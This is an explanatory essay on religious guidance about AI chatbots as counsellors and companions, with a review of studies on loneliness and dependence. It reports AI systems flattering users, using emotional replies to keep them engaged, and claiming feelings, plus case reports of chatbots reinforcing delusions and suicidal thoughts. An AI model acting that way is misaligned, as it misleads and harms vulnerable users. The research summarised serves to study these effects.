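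Finegold (2025), in *Should You Pose Your Questions About Judaism to AI?*, quotes a Talmudic rule that if one sage rules that something is forbidden, the questioner may not ask another sage to permit it. Asking a chatbot again takes one click, and the answer can change. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Michael Broyde, a law professor and former director of a rabbinical court, describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 whether a man of priestly descent who is married to another man may give the priestly blessing in synagogue. Broyde found almost nothing written on the question and was surprised by how well the chatbot handled it. It first answered that the man might technically be allowed to, but in a longer essay that Broyde then requested, it wrote that many authorities would probably consider him ineligible.

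Klapper expects AI to do better than the local rabbi on the vast majority of questions fairly soon, partly because it is endlessly patient. He still objects to letting it make decisions, because someone has to answer for them. In biblical law, a person who sins by mistake brings an offering, and Klapper asks who would bring it if the AI was wrong. Muslim scholars raise the same issue about muftis. Klapper thinks a questioner can pass some of the responsibility to a rabbi but keeps all of it when she asks a chatbot. Neither he nor Avraham thinks this makes a correct answer about the soup any less correct.

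Orthodox Jews do not use phones on the Sabbath, so if the accident happened after sunset, she would have to walk to her rabbi's house instead of asking a chatbot. Nevins's Conservative ruling is less strict about speech. He treats typing instructions to a machine on the Sabbath as a biblical offence, but speaking them as a breach of a lesser, rabbinic rule, which can be set aside for reasons such as illness or human dignity.

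### Intimacy and the demon responsa

Jewish authorities have written far less about companionship. No movement's law committee appears to have ruled on AI friends or partners. The fullest halakhic discussion is Jewish Vues' essay *AI Companions*, which is one writer's opinion and not a ruling. The writer asks whether intimacy with an AI companion, especially a lifelike robot, could count as adultery.

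In halakha, adultery means intercourse between a married woman and a man who is not her husband. A wife who commits it willingly may not stay with her husband. The writer looks for a precedent in old responsa about women who said they had slept with a demon.

- Meir of Lublin, a rabbi in Poland around 1600, ruled that this was not adultery. The biblical verse on adultery refers to a "man", and the Talmud reads that word as excluding animals. He argued that it excluded demons too. Chaim Yosef David Azulai agreed in the eighteenth century.
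- Chaim Rapoport, also in the eighteenth century, thought it might be adultery. People cannot have children with animals, but the Talmud mentions someone who may have been the son of a human and a female demon. He reasoned that demons might therefore be close enough to humans for the law to apply.
- Chaim Sofer studied rabbinic legends about demons and found that female demons could bear children to men, but male demons could not father children with women. He concluded that a woman who slept with a male demon had not committed adultery.

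The writer concludes that most authorities would classify a robot as an inanimate object, so using one would not be adultery. Rapoport's stricter argument leads to the same result because it depends on the possibility of children, and a robot cannot father any. A chatbot that exists only on a screen fits the legal definition of adultery even less.

The writer stresses that this is not permission. AI companions may lead to forbidden sexual thoughts and acts, and contemporary rabbis need to give guidance. Ilyas Patel reached much the same position in Islamic law.

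The writer also raises objections that do not depend on demons. A spouse who gives emotional energy to a chatbot may be having an "emotional affair", which the Latter-day Saint apostle David Bednar also warned about. The writer thinks companions that mirror their users, which also worry Pope Leo XIV, may encourage narcissism. The writer accepts that a companion could comfort isolated people and even help them grow, but suggests that some people must "hit rock bottom" before they look for real company. This is a harsh reason to withhold comfort, and the writer offers no evidence for it.

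Two other rabbis have commented on the subject more generally, but neither says whether a Jew may keep an AI friend as well as human ones. Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi who works with Jews in the technology industry and favours using AI, warns that attributing emotions or a soul to it risks turning a tool into an idol, Jewish Insider reported. Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis speaks of a "theology of presence", meaning that people need someone to turn up, listen and hold them.

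## What do Buddhist and Hindu organisations say?

Buddhists and Hindus have less religious guidance on chatbots to choose from than Jews, who can consult rabbis who have issued rulings. No national Buddhist body appears to have published guidance on AI friends or on taking advice from a chatbot, and no organisation speaks for all Hindus. Most published opinion comes from individual monks, teachers and scholars. Richardson (2026), in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, acknowledges that some traditions have made no formal statement and relies on the views of their members instead.

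### What Buddhist bodies have done

Thailand's Sangha Supreme Council, which governs the country's sangha (monastic community) and can punish monks, could make rules on AI. In 1955 it forbade monks to predict lottery numbers and threatened to discipline or defrock offenders, according to The Thaiger's *Buddhist council bans monks from acting as lottery seers*. On AI, Thai officials have worried mainly about the reputation of monks. In April 2024 the National Office of Buddhism asked the Cyber Police to investigate nine images, apparently made with AI, that showed monks racing motorcycles and playing musical instruments, Prachatai English reported. Thai monks also write about AI as scholars. Chotimunto (2025), in *Buddhism and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is already part of daily life whether or not society is ready, but the article is not a statement of the council's position.

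Sri Lanka's monastic orders do not appear to have published anything in English on AI companionship or counsel. Bhutan's government asked for an English version of BuddhaBot Plus, a chatbot trained on ancient scriptures, so that 200 monks and nuns could try it, according to TrendWatching's *Bhutan's monks and nuns use AI chatbot trained on ancient Buddhist texts*. The pilot suggests that the authorities accept AI as an aid to monastic study, but it does not include advice for lay people. No Japanese school of Buddhism seems to have issued guidance on AI companions. However, Richardson notes that representatives of Eastern religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima in 2024, thereby endorsing the principle that people should know when they are dealing with a machine.

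The Jogye Order, South Korea's largest Buddhist order, has come closest to writing rules. On 6 May 2026 its monks held a refuge ceremony, in which a person commits to the Buddha, his teaching and the community, for a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall. They named it Gabi. A lay Buddhist normally undertakes not to kill, steal, lie, engage in sexual misconduct or take intoxicants, as Asia Business Daily explained. The order wrote five different precepts for robots, which Buddhistdoor Global's *Humanoid Robot “Gabi” Takes Precept Vows at Buddhist Temple in South Korea* lists:

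- Respect life and do not harm it.
- Do not damage other robots or objects.
- Obey humans and do not talk back.
- Do not behave or speak deceptively.
- Save energy and do not overcharge.

Venerable Seong Won, who heads the order's cultural affairs department, called these the minimum rules for robots and hoped that people outside Buddhism would adopt them too. The order used Gemini and ChatGPT to help draft the rules.

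The precepts are rules for machines, so they don't help users decide whether an AI companion is good for them. The precept against deception would rule out a companion that poses as human. The precept on obedience suits a robot in a crowded temple, but it would make a chatbot a bad adviser, because a chatbot that never talks back cannot tell users they are wrong.

Some of the order's own monks disliked the ceremony. Venerable Jeongnyeom, abbot of Woljeongsa Temple, said that ordaining an AI or dressing it in robes came from "a failure to deeply understand the AI era", and that the Buddhist world was being "somewhat negligent" about ethical guidance (Kim, 2026, *Woljeongsa abbot hints at run for Jogye Order chief*). Jeongnyeom was considering a run for the order's top administrative post, which gave him a reason to criticise its leadership, but his criticism about guidance was fair. In 2024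 the order introduced a chatbot that uses Buddhist scriptures to answer questions (Choi, 2024, *Buddhism meets new audience through AI*), but the order does not appear to have advised lay people on when to use one.

The Dalai Lama has encouraged discussion of AI but does not appear to have issued guidance on chatbots. In October 2025 the Mind & Life Institute, which he helped to found, brought more than 120 scientists, monastics and policymakers to Dharamsala, his home in India, to discuss minds, AI and ethics. He received the participants and praised such dialogues. One speaker, the Tibetan monk Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, said that AI cannot love but can help people love better, and urged people to use it to connect with others, not to avoid them. The Vatican had proposed a similar test nine months earlier.

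Western Buddhists have mostly worked through research groups and magazines. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists religious efforts on AI. Its Buddhist entries are the Dharamsala dialogue, the Buddhism & AI Initiative, several papers and a blog. It lists no national sangha.

### Attachment and good friends

Buddhists trace suffering to craving, the thirst for pleasant things to continue and unpleasant ones to stop. A Buddhist teacher would therefore want to know whether an AI companion makes its user crave more. In the Harvard experiments on companion apps, emotional replies to users' goodbyes kept them talking mainly by making them curious or angry. Buddhists count anger among the three poisons of the mind, along with greed and delusion, so they have strong grounds to object to a company that profits from provoking it. They also value attention, which meditation trains.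 Richardson reports that Buddhists of different traditions worry about AI's effect on freedom of attention, especially in children, and that many want policies to protect it.

The same teaching makes it harder to treat human company as the cure, because Buddhists also regard clinging to friends, spouses and even teachers as a source of suffering. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, called attachment the "near enemy" of loving-kindness because people easily mistake one for the other. On this view, a widow who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes each evening and sleeps well might have less to worry about than a man obsessed with a human girlfriend.

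Pope Leo XIV fears that chatbot users will lose the desire for human company. Buddhists would not regard losing that desire as harmful in itself, since monks give up family life and some spend years alone in forests. But monks withdraw to weaken their cravings, while someone who checks a companion app forty times a day has probably developed a new craving.

Buddhists also have a high standard for friendship. In one early text, the Buddha tells his attendant Ananda that good friendship is the whole of the spiritual life. In another, he warns a young householder against the flatterer, who goes along with his wrongdoing and praises him to his face. A chatbot whose training has made it sycophantic closely resembles the flatterer, though a better one might not.

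Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, considers whether AI could be a *kalyanamitra*, the "virtuous friend" who helps a Buddhist towards enlightenment. Young Chinese Buddhists have talked and practised with Xian'er, a robot monk that its temple built to attract visitors. She thinks it has become something like a *kalyanamitra* to them, but she is not sure that it should. Buddhists already have silent and mysterious relationships with bodhisattvas, beings who help others towards enlightenment, and she asks why anyone would replace these relationships with something that seems easier to control.

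### Right speech and the monk who did not exist

Right speech, part of the Buddha's eightfold path, means avoiding lies, divisive talk, harsh words and idle chatter. Yang Mun gave Buddhist teachers a clear case to apply it to. Shalev Hani, an Israeli marketer, used AI to create the character, an elderly monk in a saffron robe with 2.5 million Instagram followers. Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) reports that the monk's website insisted he was real and offered a 30-day "healing journey" for $49.99. Hani said he had made more than $300,000 from the character.

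Venerable Juewei, who directs a centre for Humanistic Buddhism at Nan Tien Institute in Australia, told the news service that her main concern was "that this is a lie". She also objected to the sales, saying that the dharma, the Buddha's teaching, is for practising, not for making money. "You can't just put on a robe and start teaching," said Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist in California. She looked through the account with Religion News Service and found the monk recommending coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back pain.

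Both women spoke as individual teachers, but few Buddhists would defend a character who lies about his birth to sell courses. Companion apps are harder to judge. Buddhists judge an act mainly by the intention behind it, and software that predicts text has no intention to deceive. At Dharamsala the philosopher Shaun Gallagher warned against believing a chatbot that professes compassion, because it has only produced words. If a companion tells its user that it missed her, any lie is the responsibility of the company that designed it to say so. Some users know it is fiction and enjoy it anyway. A strict reader could still call such conversations idle chatter, although that objection would also apply to much of what human friends say to each other.

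Peter Hershock, a scholar at the East-West Center in Honolulu, told Columbia News Service that the fake monk's popularity "speaks to a real need". Young people want confidential, nonjudgmental advice, and he thinks nobody should dismiss that.

### Can a machine teach the dharma?

The idea of skilful means (*upaya*) gives many Buddhists a reason to welcome chatbots. It allows a teacher to use whatever method helps a particular listener. In the Lotus Sutra, a father sees his children playing inside a burning house. They ignore his warnings, so he tells them that toy carts are waiting outside, and they run out. The Buddha's disciple agrees that the father told no lie, because he saved the children. By this reasoning, a temple may use a robot or a chatbot to reach people who would never sit through a sermon.

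In the Lotus Sutra's parable of the burning house, a father who knows his children promises them carts to get them out of the fire. A defender of Yang Mun might excuse him on the same grounds, since some followers felt better after watching him. But a company that earns more the longer people talk has a reason to make promises that keep them talking, even when leaving would be better for them.

The Christian churches base much of their case against AI teachers on the belief that God made human beings in his image. Buddhists don't believe in a creator who gives each person a soul, or in a permanent self, which makes a machine teacher easier to accept. Travagnin cites Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, who held that Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening, pervades everything, including AI. In a conversation with scientists in 1987, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness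 might one day enter a computer.

Jack Meng-Tat Chia, a historian at the National University of Singapore, objects on other grounds. NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026) summarises his argument that robots are not sentient, cannot experience suffering or inner peace, and cannot care about anyone. The point about suffering is the most distinctively Buddhist. The Buddha taught from his own experience of suffering and finding the way out, which a machine that has never suffered lacks. The machine could still explain his teachings, as a printed scripture does.

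Zen puts particular weight on lineage, and its teachers also authorise their successors in person, through a chain they trace back to the Buddha. In *What AI Can't Know*, an essay for the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar, Crockett argues that ethical wisdom passes "warm hand to warm hand" and that nobody can program compassion. Yet in 2024 Jundo Cohen, a Zen priest in Japan, ordained an AI called Emi Jido. Ordination in Zen is separate from authority to teach. Cohen told the Associated Press that the AI was "not meant to replace human interactions", according to KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026). Emi Jido's developer had not released it, because she wanted to train it further in good values.

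Hershock told the same reporters that effort is crucial to Buddhist practice and that AI promises to remove some of it, which he called dangerous. Southern Baptists say something similar about sermons. By this argument, a meditator can save some reading by asking a chatbot to explain impermanence, but she still has to watch her own thoughts come and go.

### Hindu gurus and their AI versions

Many Hindus believe that a person needs a guru to reach *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth. Some prominent gurus now offer AI versions of themselves. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) reports that Jaggi Vasudev, whom his followers call Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions using his teachings, and that Deepak Chopra, a self-help author in California, has "Digital Deepak". Chopra's costs 50 cents for half an hour or $10 a month, according to Religion News Service's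 *How Deepak Chopra's AI Spirituality Is Hijacking Spiritual Hunger*. Followers who look to these men for guidance will probably conclude that asking a chatbot is acceptable, though a guru who sells an AI version of himself has a financial interest in their believing this.

Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, says AI can help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality". A project at the University of Texas trained an AI on more than 1,000 hours of his classes and lectures, and its developers invited him to test it. He told Religion News Service that it "performed very well" and could even point him to the moment in a video where he had said something. He still objects to the term "AI guru" because, he said, "the teacher embodies the teaching" and must have lived it. He compared a teacher to a *diya*, a small oil lamp, which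 can light another lamp once it is burning.

Sarvapriyananda concedes that the AI gives accurate answers, so its accuracy can't refute this argument, which depends on the belief that a teacher passes on something besides information. Followers of the Self-Realization Fellowship, a Los Angeles-based organisation founded by Paramahansa Yogananda in 1920, share this belief, although Yogananda died in 1952. Brother Govindananda, a monk of the fellowship, told Bharath that a guru, living or not, gives a disciple something that no chatbot could. He sees AI as the next step after books in making Yogananda's words available, and the fellowship is moving slowly so that its tool doesn't invent answers.

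The theologian Noreen Herzfeld told Bharath that spiritual awakening requires physical presence, because Christians and Hindus believe the eyes are windows to the soul. The fellowship's members would have to disagree, or at least explain how a guru they have never met can guide them.

Some human gurus also give bad counsel. After Kripa Vaidyanathan's niece died in a car crash in 2024, a well-known guru told the niece's mother that the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan thought this was cruel. The family, in Chennai, turned to ChatGPT, which they found easier because it did not judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, though his time is limited. One family's story cannot show how often gurus give such counsel.

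Hindu worship may also make some devotees more comfortable with machines. Hindus pray before *murtis*, images that they believe hold divine energy. The anthropologist Holly Walters suggests that technology can become another vessel for the gods, according to an article that Madan republished. A priest normally consecrates a murti before worship, inviting the god to be present, but nobody does this for a chatbot that speaks as Krishna. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University in Boston, told Bharath that a sacred text also needs a community to interpret it, without which it is "just words on a page".

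Hindu organisations have said less. The G20 Interfaith Forum notes that Chinmay Pandya, of the Gayatri Parivar movement, has spoken on AI and held an event with Indian ministers. In her entry on Hindu concerns, Richardson describes the declaration from the AI summit India hosted in 2026 as grounded in Hindu principles of welfare and universal happiness. The declaration came from a government summit and covers matters such as access and economic growth, so it gives Hindus no guidance on whether to confide in a chatbot.

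### How norms form without a rule

When no one can issue a rule for everyone, teachers and temples try new practices, and other believers copy them or object. Chia points out that Buddhists adapted to woodblock printing and later to livestreamed sermons without needing a council to approve either for all Buddhists. Gabi's ceremony and Jeongnyeom's criticism are part of the same process. It is slow, and people with something to sell, such as Hani, can move faster than monks who want to discuss a new practice first.

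Some Buddhist and Hindu bodies can control part of how AI is used for religious counsel. Thailand's Sangha Supreme Council could forbid monks from using chatbots to answer lay people's questions, much as it forbade lottery predictions, but lay people could still ask a chatbot directly. An organisation that looks after a guru's writings can decide how its own AI uses them. It has less control over general-purpose chatbots, which may have been trained on the same books and lectures.

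Disciples also decide which teachers matter, much as David Bashevkin says Jewish communities do with rabbis. Sarvapriyananda's view will matter to people who already study with him, but it may mean little to Vy Le, a mindfulness instructor in San Diego, who told Bharath that the era of gurus is over and that AI is helping people find an "inner guru".

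## Does the evidence support the warnings?

Religious bodies rarely cite studies when they warn people about chatbots, but many of their warnings are predictions that researchers can test. Four of them recur across the traditions:

- Friendship with a chatbot displaces friendship with people.
- It makes users dependent on the chatbot.
- It deceives vulnerable people.
- A chatbot's advice flatters its users and weakens their moral judgment.

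Researchers have run experiments that bear on all four warnings. Many clergy also hold that a simulated relationship is not a relationship, a claim that no experiment could settle.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Gallup's researchers warned that the link they found between AI friends and loneliness did not show which came first. A woman who moves to a new city, knows nobody there, and starts talking to a chatbot might tell a survey that she is lonely and uses a chatbot every day. The move caused both, but her answers would match those of a woman whose chatbot had drawn her away from her friends.

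Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn thinks the effect may run in both directions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But an event such as a move or a bereavement could explain either pattern.

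A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Each group then has roughly the same number of newcomers to a city, so a clear difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the chatbot. However, the trial tests only what the researchers assign people to do.

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from one to four)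 and 0.05 for socialising (on a scale from zero to five). Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show the effect of having one.

### Do chatbots replace friends?

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano at Princeton University assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

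AI companions can ease loneliness for a time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and his co-authors, reports that people who talked to one every day for a week felt less lonely after a session than before it, though the relief shrank as the week went on. In another experiment, in the version published in 2026, a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did.

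There is less evidence that chatbots provide longer-lasting relief. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry, every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported. Sam improved students' moods more than the diary did, but didn't reduce their loneliness any more. These results are compatible with De Freitas's, because De Freitas measured how people felt just before and after a conversation, while the UBC researchers compared the start of the study with day 15.

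*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, found signs that chatbots displace time with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread, and researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small). People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them.

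Pope Leo XIV predicts that people will lose the desire for human company, which could begin before they spend less time with friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

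In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. These effects are small. They appeared within weeks, so nobody knows whether they would grow, level off or fade over several years. They fit Leo's description of people who find friends harder work after using a companion that mirrors them.

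### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford looked for something close to craving in the Buddhist sense. They adjusted an AI model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The researchers had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation.

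In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Yet those who used the warm versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their mental health and social connections were no better. People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics.

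Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing early signs of dependence, because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while extreme warmth put people off. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the level that had the greatest effect.

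Other results suggest that most people can stop using a chatbot. Four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again had stopped using chatbots. The evidence therefore supports the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit W. Gong's warning about emotional dependence as advice for a minority of users, though nobody can yet reliably predict who they are.

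### Who is deceived?

Adults in these trials knew they were talking to software, but a month of conversation still changed some of their beliefs. After using a warm version, people in the British trial scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious, though most still thought it was not. A single conversation had no such effect. The warm and cold versions came from the same model, so the change came from how the AI talked, not from anything users had learned about it.

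Guingrich and Graziano found no link between how lonely people were at the start and how humanlike they later judged the chatbot Replika to be. People who said they wanted company or support at that moment did judge it more humanlike, and those who judged it more humanlike also reported more benefit to their relationships. But their scores on a standard measure of social health had not changed, so some users may overestimate how much a companion is helping them.

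The clergy's concern for isolated users has some support. Companion users with few social ties who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). This is a correlation, though, and may arise because unhappy people have more reason to confide in a chatbot.

Trials of this size also can't reliably detect rare, severe harms. If a chatbot caused delusions in one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly include no cases. The main evidence for such harms is therefore case reports, and Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) warns that companions designed to agree with users can reinforce psychotic beliefs and suicidal feelings.

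### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery by AI models in personal advice is well documented. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human answers came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a person's own pastor or rabbi.

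The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. The flattered group rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. Imaginary quarrels produced larger effects. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiments do not show how many people later apologised.

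In one of the experiments, half the participants believed the advice came from a person and half believed it came from an AI, but this made no difference to the effect. Telling people when they are dealing with a machine, as the Rome Call recommends, protects honesty, but this evidence suggests it would not protect them from flattery.

Other researchers have found that flattering advice can do some good. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI before deciding. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together in their decisions than people who had not talked to the AI. Conlon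 and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite. Participants seem to have discounted the flattery and kept the useful information, though people who rarely used AI did this less well.

A chatbot can supply relevant facts about investing, but when someone describes a quarrel, it has heard only one side. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 draft, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. But in a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. There is good evidence that flattery makes people less ready to apologise, but only weak evidence of a wider decline in moral judgment.

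In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments. A woman who has fallen out with her sister could therefore ask a chatbot to make her sister's case, but she would have to want to hear it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

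### Is a simulated relationship a relationship?

The theologian Noreen Herzfeld doubts that there is anyone on the other side of a conversation with a chatbot, so her objection would remain even if a better chatbot made every user less lonely. A researcher named Epley made a similar point to Fortune (2026), saying that conversations with chatbots give people no sense of being known because "there's nothing there". Whether anything is there is a philosophical question, but studies can test whether people feel known, and the answers differ. Flattered participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

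The religious argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A friendship exists only if each friend cares about the other for the other's own sake.
2. Only a being that can feel or want something can care about anyone.
3. A chatbot cannot feel or want anything.
4. Therefore nobody can have a friendship with a chatbot, however well it talks.

The first premise, that a relationship needs two parties, goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought it would be absurd to call a fondness for wine friendship, because wine cannot return the affection and nobody wishes it well for its own sake. The obvious objection is that people value many one-sided bonds, as when a son visits a father whose dementia has left him unable to recognise anyone, or a widow talks to her late husband's photograph. Clergy can reply that these bonds involve a real person who loved, or still can feel, and that a Christian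 widow believes her husband is alive with God. An atheist sees prayer as one-sided too, while a believer thinks that God hears and answers, but they disagree about whether God exists rather than whether a relationship needs two parties.

The objector could give up the word "friendship" and say that a chatbot offers some other relationship worth having, as a diary or a character in a novel does. Most religious bodies could accept this, but they would then be concerned about whether users keep that relationship distinct from friendship, since a chatbot, unlike a diary, can say that it missed its user.

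Some philosophers would reject the second premise, arguing that caring about someone means acting reliably for that person's good, which software could do better than a forgetful friend. But a heart monitor does this for a patient, and nobody thinks it cares. A company can also change a chatbot's apparent concern overnight, as Replika's users discovered when their companions' behaviour changed.

The third premise is the least certain. Leo XIV states it flatly, but the Dalai Lama has left open the possibility that a computer could be conscious, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. What a chatbot says about its feelings is poor evidence, because its training could produce the same words whether or not it had any. Users' impressions are also poor evidence, since the British trial showed that a warmer style was enough to change them. Users therefore have little reason to believe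 that their chatbot cares about them, though none of this proves that it feels nothing.

Even a conscious chatbot might not be a friend. It would still have to pass Herzfeld's test of gladness, and it is hard to see how it could if its makers had trained it to please every customer and it had no way to leave.

The strongest practical objection concerns people who have no one. A housebound widow may not care whether her evening conversation counts as friendship if it makes the evening bearable. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life to a machine that could give them any experience they liked, because they want to do things and not merely feel that they have done them. But Nozick's machine would replace a full life, while the widow may otherwise have no one to talk to.

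The best religious reply is that the widow needs to give as well as receive. In his encyclical, Leo XIV links fulfilment to "mutual care" and writes that "no one is so weak that they cannot play their part". He was writing about building a better society, but this applies to her too. It also matches what the UBC researchers saw. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return another student's kindness. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, though the trial did not test this explanation. A parish that took this idea seriously might ask the widow to phone another housebound member each evening.

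### Adults and minors

The trials in adults do not show that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day damages friendships within a month, or that it provides a lasting cure for loneliness. The evidence better supports caution about long daily use and about treating a chatbot's opinion on a quarrel as a verdict. It gives clergy little reason to tell an isolated person to give up an AI companion that comforts her, because none of these trials focused on people with almost no human contact. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, thinks AI companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people. Psychiatric Times also suggests using them to help people with social anxiety or autism practise conversation.

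Evidence on children is much thinner. None of these trials tested schoolchildren, and results from adults may not carry over to them as people expect. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, older participants tended to become more dependent. The case for protecting minors rests mainly on surveys, such as Common Sense Media's finding that younger teenagers trust companions more than older ones do, and on individual tragedies. Psychiatric Times reports that a 14-year-old boy died after a chatbot encouraged him to act on suicidal thoughts, and that his mother sued Character.AI over his death.

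Researchers may never run a decisive trial, because few ethics boards would let them assign lonely 13-year-olds to an AI companion for a year. Stricter rules for children are therefore a precaution, and a reasonable one, because a child probably loses little by going without an AI companion but may miss practice at making friends by relying on one. The Southern Baptist researchers' advice that people spend more time with a withdrawn teenager is sensible whatever later studies find.

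## How do religious chatbots put the norms into practice?

Some religious bodies, gurus and ordinary believers have built their own chatbots. The builders must decide questions that a sermon can leave open, including which texts the chatbot may use, whether it cites them, whether it talks like a reference tool or a holy person, and when it refers the user to a person. These decisions work as norms because they shape every answer, even for users who have never read a fatwa or an encyclical.

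### Whose texts count

Muslim scholars disagree about yoga, which began as a Hindu spiritual practice. MUIS, Singapore's Islamic council, allows it for health if people leave out the chants, meditation and spiritual symbols. Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid, who founded the website Islam Q&A, forbids every form of it. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) includes both in its collection of 14 rulings. A chatbot's answer to a woman with back pain who asked about joining a yoga class would depend on whether it drew only on MUIS's guidance or only on al-Munajjid's rulings.

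Islamic chatbots differ widely in which sources they rely on and whether they disclose them. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, lists several that use only the Quran, one called WisQu that follows Shia law, and some, such as IslamicGPT, that disclose no sources. He worries that a chatbot tends to write one fluent answer where jurists hold several views, presenting one school's opinion as the whole of Islamic law.

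Ansari is an Islamic chatbot that has handled more than 140,000 conversations. Its independent developers placed it in the Sunni tradition and instructed it to set out the main positions without choosing between them. On a test of Islamic law, its answers still leaned towards the Shafi'i school, one of the four Sunni schools.

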